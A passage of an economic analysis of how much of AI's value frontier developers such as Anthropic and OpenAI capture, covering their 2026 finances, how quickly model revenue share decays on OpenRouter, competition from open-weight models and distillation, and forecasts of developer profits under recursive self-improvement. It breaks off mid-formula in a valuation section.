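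The survey also measures the value of all AI tools together. Most people would lose far less if one chatbot disappeared than if all of them did, and the researchers found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A developer can therefore collect a small share of the total value and still earn more than the value its own product adds beyond what rivals already offer.

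### Revenue and margins

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026, gave outsiders their first detailed look at its finances. Customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year provided 74 percent of its revenue, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Usage-based charges brought in 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and subscriptions the rest. OpenAI has focused more on consumers than Anthropic has, but its president said in November that businesses now provide most of its revenue too.

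| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit | $2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating margin, previous quarter | 19% | −150% |

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research and training, but before interest and tax. The Anthropic figures come from its amended prospectus, as summarised in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The figure for OpenAI's loss comes from *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

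Both adjusted figures leave out share-based pay. Anthropic's also leaves out charitable charges. With everything included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) that OpenAI's share-based pay was $2.6 billion. Including it brings OpenAI's full loss to about $13.5 billion. Even on the adjusted figures, the two companies together lost 31 cents per dollar of revenue.

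Anthropic looks healthier in cash terms. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over nine months, partly because share-based pay uses no cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable and notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

Part of these companies' spending goes on models that have yet to earn anything, so gross margin, which subtracts only the direct cost of serving customers, is a better guide to what the existing models earn. Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin vary widely. PitchBook (2026) put it at about 44 percent in the second quarter, before the prospectus appeared. SemiAnalysis, a firm of chip and AI analysts, estimated that the margin on running models had risen from 38 percent to over 70 percent (cited in Galileo Research, 2026).

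According to the prospectus, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter, leaving 42 percent of revenue, compared with 52 percent in the second quarter. As Sacra notes, these figures are not gross margins, because the computing bill covers more than serving customers. If 45 percent of the bill went on serving customers, as in the illustrative baseline of Gan's model of racing developers, the third-quarter gross margin would be about 74 percent before other direct costs. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* has a higher figure in its title. If that 85 percent is a gross margin, serving customers would have to take only about a quarter of the third-quarter computing bill.

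### What business users gain

By September 2026, business customers that were already paying Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, according to a retention figure from the prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A sensible company increases its use until the last dollar spent is worth about a dollar, and it gains on the dollars before that. The growth therefore suggests that many customers are better off, but we can't tell from it by how much. Some of the spending may also be experimental, and managers may later cut it.

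Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports less favourable results from a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies. Forty percent reported cost savings below 10 percent, and Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive". But a saving below 10 percent could still be large compared with the price of AI. If a company with annual costs of $50 million saved 4 percent, or $2 million, after spending $500,000 on AI and its installation, it would have a net gain of $3 for each dollar spent. It would gain nothing if it had spent $2 million.

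The share of a task's value that a developer captures can vary widely. Anthropic charges by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Its Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, so reading a 100,000-token set of contracts and writing a 10,000-token review would cost 60 cents. If this saves half an hour of work by someone who costs $60 an hour, the customer gains $29.40 and Anthropic's revenue is 2 percent of the value. But an AI agent that rereads the documents, runs searches and checks its own work could use 50 times as many tokens, which would raise the bill to $30 and leave the customer with no gain.

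Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, argues that the model with the most expensive tokens can have the lowest cost per task. A better model may finish in one attempt what a cheaper one would need several attempts to do. If so, the developer can charge more while its customers also gain more, and the share of value it captures could rise or fall.

Saved time is also an imperfect measure of value. According to Sacra, the accounting firm PwC reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. The financial gain depends on how many hours of work it eliminated, how much time staff spent checking the results, and whether faster decisions brought in more business. None of the survey or company evidence measures how much businesses would pay to keep access to AI, so there is no equivalent of the $172 billion figure for businesses.

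### Where a dollar of AI spending goes

Anthropic paid out most of each dollar it received in the third quarter.

| Use of the dollar | Cents |
|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | 58 |
| Other costs, before share-based pay and charitable charges | 27 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 15 |

Charges for a programme that matches employees' donations came to about 12 cents and share-based pay to 6 or 7 cents, which together turned the 15 cents into an overall loss of 3 cents.

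The 58 cents went mainly to cloud companies, which own data centres and rent out computing power, and through them to chip makers. Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, made a profit of $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion in its last fiscal year, or 56 cents per dollar, according to Fortune (2026). That profit is more than the revenue Anthropic and OpenAI together would collect in a year at their third-quarter pace, about $108 billion, although Nvidia has many other customers.

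A rough calculation shows how the 58 cents might divide. If the cloud company keeps 20 percent as profit, it earns 12 cents and spends the other 46 on its costs. Chips and related equipment make up about 80 percent of the cost of a data centre, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). If the same proportion applies here, 37 of the 46 cents goes on equipment, and a supplier with Nvidia's margin would keep 21 cents of that. The chip maker would then earn more from the dollar than Anthropic, whose adjusted profit is 15 cents, and the cloud company would earn nearly as much as Anthropic.

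The 21 cents is probably too high. The calculation leaves out electricity, and some equipment comes from companies with lower margins than Nvidia. Anthropic also uses chips that Google designed, and a cloud company that supplies its own chips keeps some of the profit that would otherwise go to Nvidia. The 20 percent cloud margin is an assumption. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had a 33 percent net margin across all its businesses, but much of that profit came from advertising.

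A shortage of computing capacity has increased the share of each dollar that goes to suppliers. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on short-term computing contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. If long-term capacity was a quarter cheaper, using it instead would have let the company keep another 7 cents of each dollar.

Long-term contracts may lower the price of computing, but they leave the developer with more risk. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, most of it for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments could squeeze margins if demand slows, because customers can leave at any time. The developer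 gets what remains after paying suppliers a largely fixed amount, so its share could rise quickly if sales keep growing or become negative if they don't.

Developers make some of their sales through other companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Nolan reported from the original prospectus. Such sales can make revenue figures misleading. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* discusses the difference between gross and net accounting for them. A company that reports gross revenue includes the cloud company's cut and records it as a cost, while one that reports net revenue leaves it out. Two developers with the same profit could therefore report different margins.

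Application firms build products on other companies' models. If one sold the contract review above for $5, it would pay Anthropic 60 cents for the model and have $4.40 left for staff, sales costs and profit. Anthropic's adjusted profit would be 9 cents, and the customer would still gain $25. In this example, the application firm has much more room for profit than the model developer. But if it used the agent that needs 50 times as many tokens, it would pay $30 for the model and lose $25 on every review.

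Too little public data exists to say what application firms keep on average. Developers can also compete for that money directly. Anthropic, for example, now sells its own legal product. According to Sacra, the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic started reviewing contracts.

### A range for the present capture share

For each dollar of a developer's revenue, the total benefit is the user's gain beyond the price, plus the profits of the developer and its suppliers. The table below leaves out harm to outsiders, application firms' profits and employees' gains. The middle column uses Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15 percent, with 32 cents of profit for its suppliers. The last column uses a gross margin of 70 percent, with 14 cents of profit for suppliers because serving customers uses only part of the developer's computing power.

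| User's gain beyond each $1 paid | Developer's share after research and training | Developer's share before research and training |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | 38% |
| $3 | 4% | 18% |
| $12 (the consumer estimate) | 1% | 5% |

The last column is an upper bound because it ignores the cost of developing the models. The middle column is closer to a capture share, although it includes the ordinary return that investors could have earned elsewhere and Anthropic's spending on share-based pay and donations.

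Frontier developers therefore probably capture between slightly less than zero and 10 percent of AI's value today. OpenAI's losses put the two companies' combined share below zero for now. A developer with Anthropic's adjusted margin most plausibly captures 1 to 4 percent, assuming that business users gain at least $3 beyond each dollar they pay.

That gain is the most important missing measurement. Moving it from $1 to $12 changes the developer's share by a factor of eight, while choosing between the two margins changes it by a factor of about four. Researchers could measure the gain by repeating the consumer experiment with companies, offering them real money to give up AI for a month.

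## How competition erodes the revenue of an AI model

On a marketplace where buyers can switch models freely, a leading AI model loses half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks. Its developer's share falls much more slowly, because the developer keeps releasing new models and applies what it has learned to them. Whether frontier developers can keep the few percent of AI's value they now capture therefore depends more on how long they can stay ahead than on what any one model earns.

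### Rival releases

The twelve-week figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who followed 358 model versions from 41 developers on OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles. The researchers rebuilt its past rankings from 437 archived copies of its pages, then multiplied tokens by list prices to estimate revenue.

The analysis treated each version as a separate product, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet count as two. A version's parameters stay the same after release, so it can do the same work a year later. It loses value mainly because customers can buy something better.

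The study's frontier versions ranked in the top tenth for capability at launch. Counting from the fourth week, when customers had had some time to adopt a new version, the median frontier version lost half of its revenue share in 12 weeks, three quarters in 20 weeks, and about 96 percent in a year.

Zhang and colleagues express yearly rates in log points, meaning the change in a quantity's natural logarithm. A fall of x log points leaves e^(−x) of the original amount. Their central rate for a frontier version is 3.2 log points a year, which leaves e^(−3.2), or 4 percent, after one year. Log points are convenient because they can be added across years. Two yearly falls of 0.5 log points make a fall of 1.0, which leaves 37 percent. In percentages, each of those yearly falls is 39 percent, but the total fall is 63 percent rather than 78.

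A model's revenue can hold steady while its market share shrinks if the market grows quickly enough. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year was earning only 8 percent less than in its fourth week. But OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers, and at their growth rates that median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

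Newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The researchers estimated this using a baseline of models that were at least 26 weeks old and whose prices had not changed. They assumed that the appeal of these older models had stopped changing, so if the models lost share, other products must have become more attractive. They attributed the loss to the products that gained share. A simple before-and-after comparison could not have produced this estimate, because the leading models faced a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks.

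The developer's own newer versions took another 10 to 14 percent, or about a third if customers tend to stay with the same developer. Price cuts on older models took almost nothing. The rivals' share of four fifths is uncertain, because it falls to 53 percent when year-old models are the yardstick.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that looks quite different. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' leading models hardly fell. Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to attract new use without displacing much. These comparisons cover about 20 days on either side of a launch, and a customer may well try the same company's next model first. Rivals have many more chances to win that customer over a full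 year.

Because the decline is so fast, delaying a launch is also expensive. Suppose a finished model loses value at 3.2 log points a year from the day it could have launched, in a market of constant size. Four weeks of extra testing would then reduce its lifetime revenue by about 22 percent. The loss would be smaller if rivals also waited, or if the model's customers were slower to switch models than OpenRouter's.

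### Lower prices through better models

Developers seldom cut the price of a model that is already on sale. List prices on OpenRouter changed in only 3.5 percent of weeks, and prices of heavily used models rose as often as they fell. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 70 percent a year, after allowing for speed and other features. At that rate, a job that cost $10 one year would cost about $3 the next on a newer model, and the older model would lose its customers even though its price had not changed.

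Buyers have used much of the fall in prices to get better results instead of lower bills. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its starting level in two years, but the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports slower declines within market tiers, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The models in each tier were probably improving as well.

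Cheaper AI could still raise developers' revenue if customers responded by buying much more of it. The evidence that this happens in the short run is weak. Demirer and colleagues compared companies selling the same open model and found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with about 11 percent more tokens sold, which leaves revenue almost unchanged. Some of the extra tokens came from competing sellers, so total use of AI must respond less to price. The response could be much larger over several years, as companies find new uses for AI.

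### How quickly buyers switch

Software makers on OpenRouter can switch models by editing one string of text in their code. A new frontier model typically becomes one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of arriving on OpenRouter. Software makers still need to test a new model on their own work, and it takes about five and a half weeks for half of the eventual switching to happen.

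Models lose share because applications switch to other models. A model could also lose share if the applications using it were losing business, but Zhang and colleagues found that, among 277 applications, those that relied on older models grew slightly faster than the rest.

How quickly a frontier version loses share depends on the task. Its share of programming work halves in nine weeks, compared with 22 weeks for legal work and 29 for role-play. The researchers found no decline in translation. Programming makes up half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use, so the overall figure of twelve weeks mostly reflects programming. Demand for programming is also the most sensitive to capability, presumably because a coding agent fails when its model does.

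OpenRouter's data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and the marketplace handles only about 1 percent of its market. But its customers are the buyers most ready to switch, so a new competitor is likely to win them first.

Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that applications on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. But on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the others sent over 90 percent of their tokens to a single model, which suggests that they were just trying the alternatives. However, Azure offered a narrower choice of models than OpenRouter, and OpenAI's were the only ones widely used on it during the period.

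### Open-weight models as a limit on prices

An open-weight model has publicly available trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. A closed model is available only from its developer and the developer's partners. When many companies can sell the same open-weight model, competition pushes its price toward the cost of running it. OpenAI's GPT-5 had two sellers on OpenRouter in 2025, while the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 had sixteen.

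A cheap open model limits what a closed one's developer can charge. Suppose a customer values the closed model's work on a job at $10 and the open model's poorer work at $8, and the open model costs 50 cents to use. The customer would gain $7.50 by using the open model, so the closed model's developer can charge at most $2.50. If the open model improves until its work is worth $9.50, the limit falls to $1. The customer benefits from that $1.50 reduction even without using the open model.

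In practice, closed models have sold for far more than their benchmark scores seem to justify. Demirer and colleagues found open models about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones with the same score. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) covers OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models there offered about 90 percent of closed models' performance at about a sixth of the price, but they handled only 20 percent of tokens and earned 4 percent of revenue.

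Customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's open Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on a test of graduate-level science questions (75 percent against 67 percent) and cost less (18 cents per million tokens against $2). Nagle and Yue estimated that if every customer who passed over a cheaper, higher-scoring model had switched to it, spending across the whole market in 2025 would have been about 70 percent, or $24.8 billion, lower. That total is rough because they scaled it up from OpenRouter's small part of the market.

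Customers paid the $24.8 billion for everything that prices and benchmark scores leave out, including trust, habit and the trouble of switching. Some of it probably paid for better models. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of frontier models' most impressive improvements over open models don't show up in public benchmarks.

Open models have since become far more popular. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens had risen to 69 percent by mid-2026, according to the investor Tunguz. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, attributes more than half of all use to Chinese open models and estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token had dropped by about 60 percent since March. The quality gap with closed models has narrowed too. On a widely used index, the open model Kimi K3 scores 57 and Claude Opus 5 scores 61, according to NeuronFeed's summary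 of a Mozilla report.

Closed developers still receive most of the money. If open models handle 69 percent of tokens at a sixth of the price of closed models, they account for a little over a quarter of spending. Anthropic took in more revenue in the third quarter of 2026, after much of the shift to open models had happened, than in the first half of the year. Open models may so far have taken on mostly new or low-value work, while closed models have kept the tasks where mistakes are expensive.

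### Distillation

Competitors can also catch up by distillation, which means sending a stronger model many prompts and training their own model to reproduce its answers. At the list price of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, a billion tokens of answers would cost $20,000, while a frontier training run costs $100 million to $1 billion. Competitors still need a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it, but they avoid much of the work of producing good training examples.

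No one has published an estimate of the cost of imitating an AI model comparable to Mansfield's 65 percent for industrial products. The closest evidence is the time open models take to match the best closed model. Nagle and Yue found that, on the same science test, this averaged 27 weeks in the first half of 2024, 17 in the second half and 13 in the first half of 2025. Their figures combine distillation with the open developers' own research, so they don't show how much copying contributed.

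The products that now earn the most, such as coding agents, may be getting harder to copy. An imitator can get most of what it needs from a chatbot's answers. But a coding agent learns by practising on elaborate simulated tasks that score its work. Interconnects points out that developers can hide these tasks and their prompts much more easily than answers. If so, imitators will close the gap more slowly in agents than they did in chatbots.

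### Contracts, habits, brand and computing power

Enterprise contracts protect developers mainly because changing models takes work. A company that has tested a model on its own documents, connected it to its systems and had it approved by its lawyers must repeat much of this work to switch.

Large customers, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue, also have the most to gain from switching. Suppose switching costs $20,000 in staff time and cuts the bill by 30 percent. A company that spends $100,000 a month on AI recovers the cost in about three weeks. One that spends $1,000 a month needs five and a half years, and both models will be long out of date by then. Zhang and colleagues expect models to lose enterprise revenue more slowly than they lose revenue on OpenRouter, but they had no data on enterprise revenue.

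Chatbot companies usually make a new model the default on the day of its release, so the old one loses traffic at least as fast as models do on OpenRouter. But consumer habits help the company keep its users. The marketplace studies don't cover chatbot apps, so they don't show how many users would leave for a better one.

The effect of a developer's brand is hard to separate from the quality of its models. Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63 to 88 percent less than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues compared models from the same developer, which removes most of the effect of its reputation, and found no clear penalty for being open. So customers may be avoiding particular companies, perhaps because they are unfamiliar or foreign, rather than avoiding open models in general. The results may also differ because the two studies used different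 periods and samples.

A developer selling access to its own open model typically charges 3.7 times as much as the cheapest other company running the same model. Part of that premium may pay for speed or reliability.

Scarce computing power protects companies that already have it. A rival with an equally good model can't take many customers if it lacks the chips to serve them, and Interconnects reports that the Chinese companies leading in open models constantly complain about limited computing power. But 90 companies were running models for OpenRouter's customers by December 2025, up from 27 a year earlier, so the shortage has not kept new sellers out. The shortage also raises developers' own costs, as Anthropic's short-term computing contracts did.

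### Skill carried into the next model

A single model rarely earns money long enough to look like a good investment. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, at a gross margin of 60 percent, a model must reach annualized revenue of about three times its development cost within a month of launch to break even. For a $1 billion training run, that means about $3 billion a year.

Developers keep investing because several versions can share a base model, and data, methods and experience carry over to the next model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on computing for research as on the final training runs of the versions they released.

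The researchers examined 47 releases that moved a developer ahead relative to the leading group. The lead averaged 0.51 standard deviations of capability at first, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Based on their estimate of demand, the initial lead would let a model outsell an otherwise identical rival by about four to one, and the lead remaining after a year would let it do so by 1.7 to one.

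The study's central range for this decline is 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, far below the 3.2 for a single version. The table compares these rates with others from the study.

| What is shrinking | Log points a year | Loss in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share of a frontier version | 3.2 | 96% |
| Revenue share of a large developer that stops releasing models | 2.07 | 87% |
| Price of a given level of capability | 1.24 | 71% |
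| A developer's capability lead after a strong release | 0.5 to 0.7 | 39% to 50% |
| Revenue share of each closed developer if they all stopped improving | 0.53 | 41% |

The second and last rows are predictions from the study's model of demand. In the last row, customers leave for open-weight models, which keep improving. The rate for capability leads is uncertain, and one version of the estimate is consistent with anything from 0.17 to 1.42 log points. The extra revenue from a strong release showed no measurable decline within a year, but that estimate is also imprecise.

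Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, and its share ranged from one third to two thirds. It kept its lead by releasing models often, and its frontier models typically arrived one week after a rival's.

Under Nordhaus's formula, with his growth and discount rates, a developer that captures 25 percent of the benefit at first keeps only 0.5 percent over the innovation's lifetime if its advantage fades at the rate of a single version, and 2 to 3 percent if it fades at the rate of a capability lead. Faster growth in AI's benefits would lower both shares, because more of the benefit would arrive after the advantage had faded.

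### Whether developers invest too little in better models

Zhang and colleagues found that rivals lose 74 cents for every dollar customers gain from a better model, which makes the improvement worth 17 percent more to society than to its developer. To see why, suppose an improvement gives customers $100 of value beyond what they pay. The study's demand estimates then imply the following:

| Effect of the improvement | Amount |
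|---|---|
| Developer's profit on customers won from rivals | $74 |
| Developer's profit on customers won from free services and minor models | $26 |
| Developer's profit on additional use by existing customers | $50 |
| Customers' gain beyond what they pay | $100 |
| Rivals' lost profit | −$74 |
| Total for society | $176 |

The developer gains $150, while a planner who cared about everyone in this market would count a gain of $176. If customers care more about capability, their gain and the rivals' loss rise in the same proportion, so the 0.74 does not change.

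If expected harm to people outside the market exceeds the $26 difference, the developer invests too much instead of too little. For an improvement worth $150 million to the developer, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs outsiders $26 billion would offset the entire $26 million difference.

The 17 percent threshold depends heavily on how customers respond to prices and on the developers' profit margins. The middle column below is based on ratios reported in the study, and the last column follows from the study's formulas.

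| Assumption | Rivals' loss per $100 of customers' gain | External harm that reverses the result, as a share of the developer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Customers very sensitive to price, 80% gross margin | $89 | 6% |
| Main case | $74 | 17% |
| Open-weight models gain as much ground again as in 2024–26 | $51 | 34% |
| Customers less sensitive to price, 40% gross margin | $15 | 280% |

Better open-weight models raise the threshold because closed developers then win more of their new customers from sellers that earn little or no profit. The main case uses market shares from before June 2026, so it misses part of the recent growth in open models.

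These results assume that rivals' strategies stay fixed, but a rival might respond to a better model by investing more or giving up. Zhang and colleagues also simulated two developers that choose when to release new models, and a planner still preferred more frequent releases than competition produced. The simulation treats safety testing only as part of the cost of a release, so more testing makes releases less frequent but prevents no harm. It therefore cannot show whether developers test too little.

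## Forecasts of who would profit from far more capable AI

Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. To justify that price, the company would need to earn about $150 billion to $490 billion a year by 2037. Depending on how much AI adds to the world economy, those earnings could be less than 1 percent of the total or more than 20 percent. Forecasters disagree about both the share and the total.

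### Several developers with the same ability

The first argument that developers will capture little of AI's value is that competition will push prices down toward cost. Suppose an AI system can do an hour of work that now costs $60 in wages, using $2 of computing power. A sole seller could charge almost $60. Two sellers with equally good systems and spare capacity would undercut each other until the price was close to $2, and customers would keep most of the other $58. Making the work more valuable would not help the sellers, because competition would still hold the price near $2.

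*Who will actually profit from the AI boom?* (Smith, 2025) uses this reasoning to argue against the popular idea that the owners of AI companies will end up with all the money. *Three theses on AI value capture* (Garicano and Saa-Requejo) explains why developers struggle to keep customers. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but a business that sends text to a language model has no such tie. The business also keeps the data it uses to adapt a model, and it has cheaper alternatives. In May 2026, the most used Chinese model, which is open-weight, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

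Staying ahead is expensive too. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate that, since 2016, each year's frontier models have cost about 2.4 times as much to train as the previous year's. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $80 billion in five years. They compare AI developers to EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s and spent its scanner revenue on keeping its lead. EMI's chief engineer won the Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed a rescue.

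AI developers have so far avoided EMI's problem because revenue has grown even faster than training costs. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to the CNBC figures in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026).

The argument for a low share assumes developers stay close in capability, and most of the evidence from 2026 suggests they do. On OpenRouter, a developer's lead in capability typically shrank by 39 to 50 percent in a year. PitchBook puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to 12 months. Kedrosky (2026) notes in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months, so the company can't rely on an old model for long.

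PitchBook also argues that switching costs outlast these leads. It credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with 54 percent of enterprise coding, and customers have built it into the systems they use to test and release software. Open models may also be a weaker threat than one would expect from their prices. A reply to Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay cites a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro as evidence that Chinese open models are falling further behind. But on the index mentioned earlier, the open model Kimi K3 was only four points behind Claude Opus 5, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the test.

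### Who would get the rest

If competition keeps the price of AI near its cost, the owners of anything scarce that AI needs can still charge a lot. At present, the scarce input is mainly chips. In 2025, AI chips took up 9 percent of the output of the most sought-after production process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo quote projections of 60 percent for 2026 and 90 percent for 2027. If AI later did most work cheaply, land, electricity and minerals could become the scarce goods, and their owners would gain while model developers earned ordinary returns.

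Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of the value to go to organisations that learn to use AI well. They give the example of a tax authority looking for fraud. Existing models can compare declarations and spot anomalies, but the authority must still justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, so a better model would help only a little. Similarly, the United States began a $27 billion programme in 2009 to digitise hospital records, and more than a decade later physicians spent about half their day filling them in.

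This argument is weaker for far more capable AI because it assumes that AI can't do the reorganising itself. A system that could redesign an office's procedures and prepare its legal cases would take over much of the work that now limits adoption. People might keep only the authority to decide. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that AI agents still handle less than a tenth of the activity in nearly all business functions, but this figure covers only today's systems.

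Governments could take part of the value through taxes, price controls or ownership. They could also reduce developers' profits by funding competition. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want Europe and other middle powers to fund a shared open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier, partly to stop any one provider from locking in the market. Smith expects war or other political upheaval long before a few owners could take everything. The Covid-19 vaccines, which sold for around 1 percent of their value or less, show how far political pressure can hold prices down. This assumes that governments can still tax and regulate developers, but a company whose AI gave it a large military or political advantage might be able to resist.

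### AI that builds its successor

A developer could escape this competition if its AI widened its lead. This could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

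Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates progress. In November the company added a warning to its prospectus that future models may soon reach this threshold, although no current model has (Hunt, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, 2026). Anthropic also admitted that it had not noticed past speed-ups in its research as they happened (凤凰网, *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前*, 2026). Mowshowitz reads the original prospectus as saying that self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

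A company selling shares has a reason to play up such prospects, though Anthropic listed this warning among the risks to investors. The evidence for a speed-up is also hard to interpret. Progress doesn't necessarily rise eightfold when the amount of code does, and a company that fails to notice its own speed-ups can't be measuring them well.

Faster research can turn a short lead into a large one. If a developer is three months ahead of its rival when AI makes its research four times as fast, then by the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in a year. The rival then speeds up too, but the gap in progress remains that large, even though the rival is still only three months behind.

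Whether the gap keeps growing depends on how strongly a system's ability affects the speed of further research. A simple model is:

speed of improvement = c × ability^φ

Here c is a constant. If φ is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. If φ is below 1, the ratio shrinks and the rival catches up. If φ is above 1, the ratio grows, and even a small lead can become overwhelming.

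A lasting advantage therefore requires φ to be above 1 or at least close to it, enough computing power to keep research going at the faster pace, and rivals that can't copy the results. *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026, so the cost of running many more experiments could become a limit. Human oversight could also be a limit, since Anthropic wrote that it does not intend to let Claude develop frontier models autonomously without effective human supervision.

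Self-improvement could even make developers more alike. They buy similar chips and train on similar data. If each has an AI that can search for better training methods, they may all find methods that work about equally well, and would be back to competing on price.

AI developers would still differ in the data they collect from users. Google pulled ahead of Microsoft in search because more searches led to better results, which attracted more searches. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that AI developers can repeat this in most industries, because business contracts usually forbid them to train on customers' data. They accept that it might work in coding and describe self-improvement as the extreme case of the same process.

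So far, AI's help with research has not made developers' leads last. In the OpenRouter data, which run to October 2026, leads still fade within months, even though Anthropic's engineers were already relying heavily on AI by then. But an average over more than two years could hide a recent change.

### A larger market and scarce computing power

If AI can do whole jobs, its developers would compete for spending on wages as well as software. Labour income is roughly half of world output, or about $60 trillion a year. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for valuing companies, estimated that Anthropic was worth $1.48 trillion before its shares began trading, based on the path he considered most likely. On that path, its revenue reaches nearly $1 trillion in 2036, according to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). If the world economy grows by 5 percent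 a year in dollar terms, that revenue would equal about 1 percent of world labour income that year.

Moving from the software market to the larger labour market raises developers' profit but not necessarily their share of the value, which still depends on competition. Suppose AI does 100 billion hours of the $60-an-hour work at a cost of $2 an hour, and competition leaves developers with a profit of 50 cents an hour. They earn $50 billion. If the people who used to do the work find something equally valuable to do, the total benefit is $5.8 trillion, so the developers' share is under 1 percent. A monopolist would keep nearly all of the $5.8 trillion.

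Scarce computing power would weaken that competition. The two sellers in the first example had spare capacity. If neither had enough chips to serve the other's customers, they would have no reason to cut prices toward $2.

Developers' contracts then determine how much of the extra money they keep. Garicano and Saa-Requejo believe that suppliers are holding contract prices for advanced computing power far below its value to help the market grow. A developer that has rented a chip worth $5 an hour for $2 gains $3 an hour until the contract ends, when the supplier can ask for more.

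Garfinkle reports that Anthropic may buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX through 2029. Such contracts pay off only if chips stay scarce. Anthropic also depends on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for computing power, and Kedrosky points out that all three sell competing services. In a severe shortage, they could give their own products priority.

### The profit behind $1.75 trillion

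Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed, according to Ingram's *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (2026). The company was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading.

The price of a share reflects the profits that investors expect, discounted for the wait and the risk. If profits start next year and then grow at a steady rate, g, and investors require a return of r, the first year's profit must be:

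profit = valuation × (r − g)

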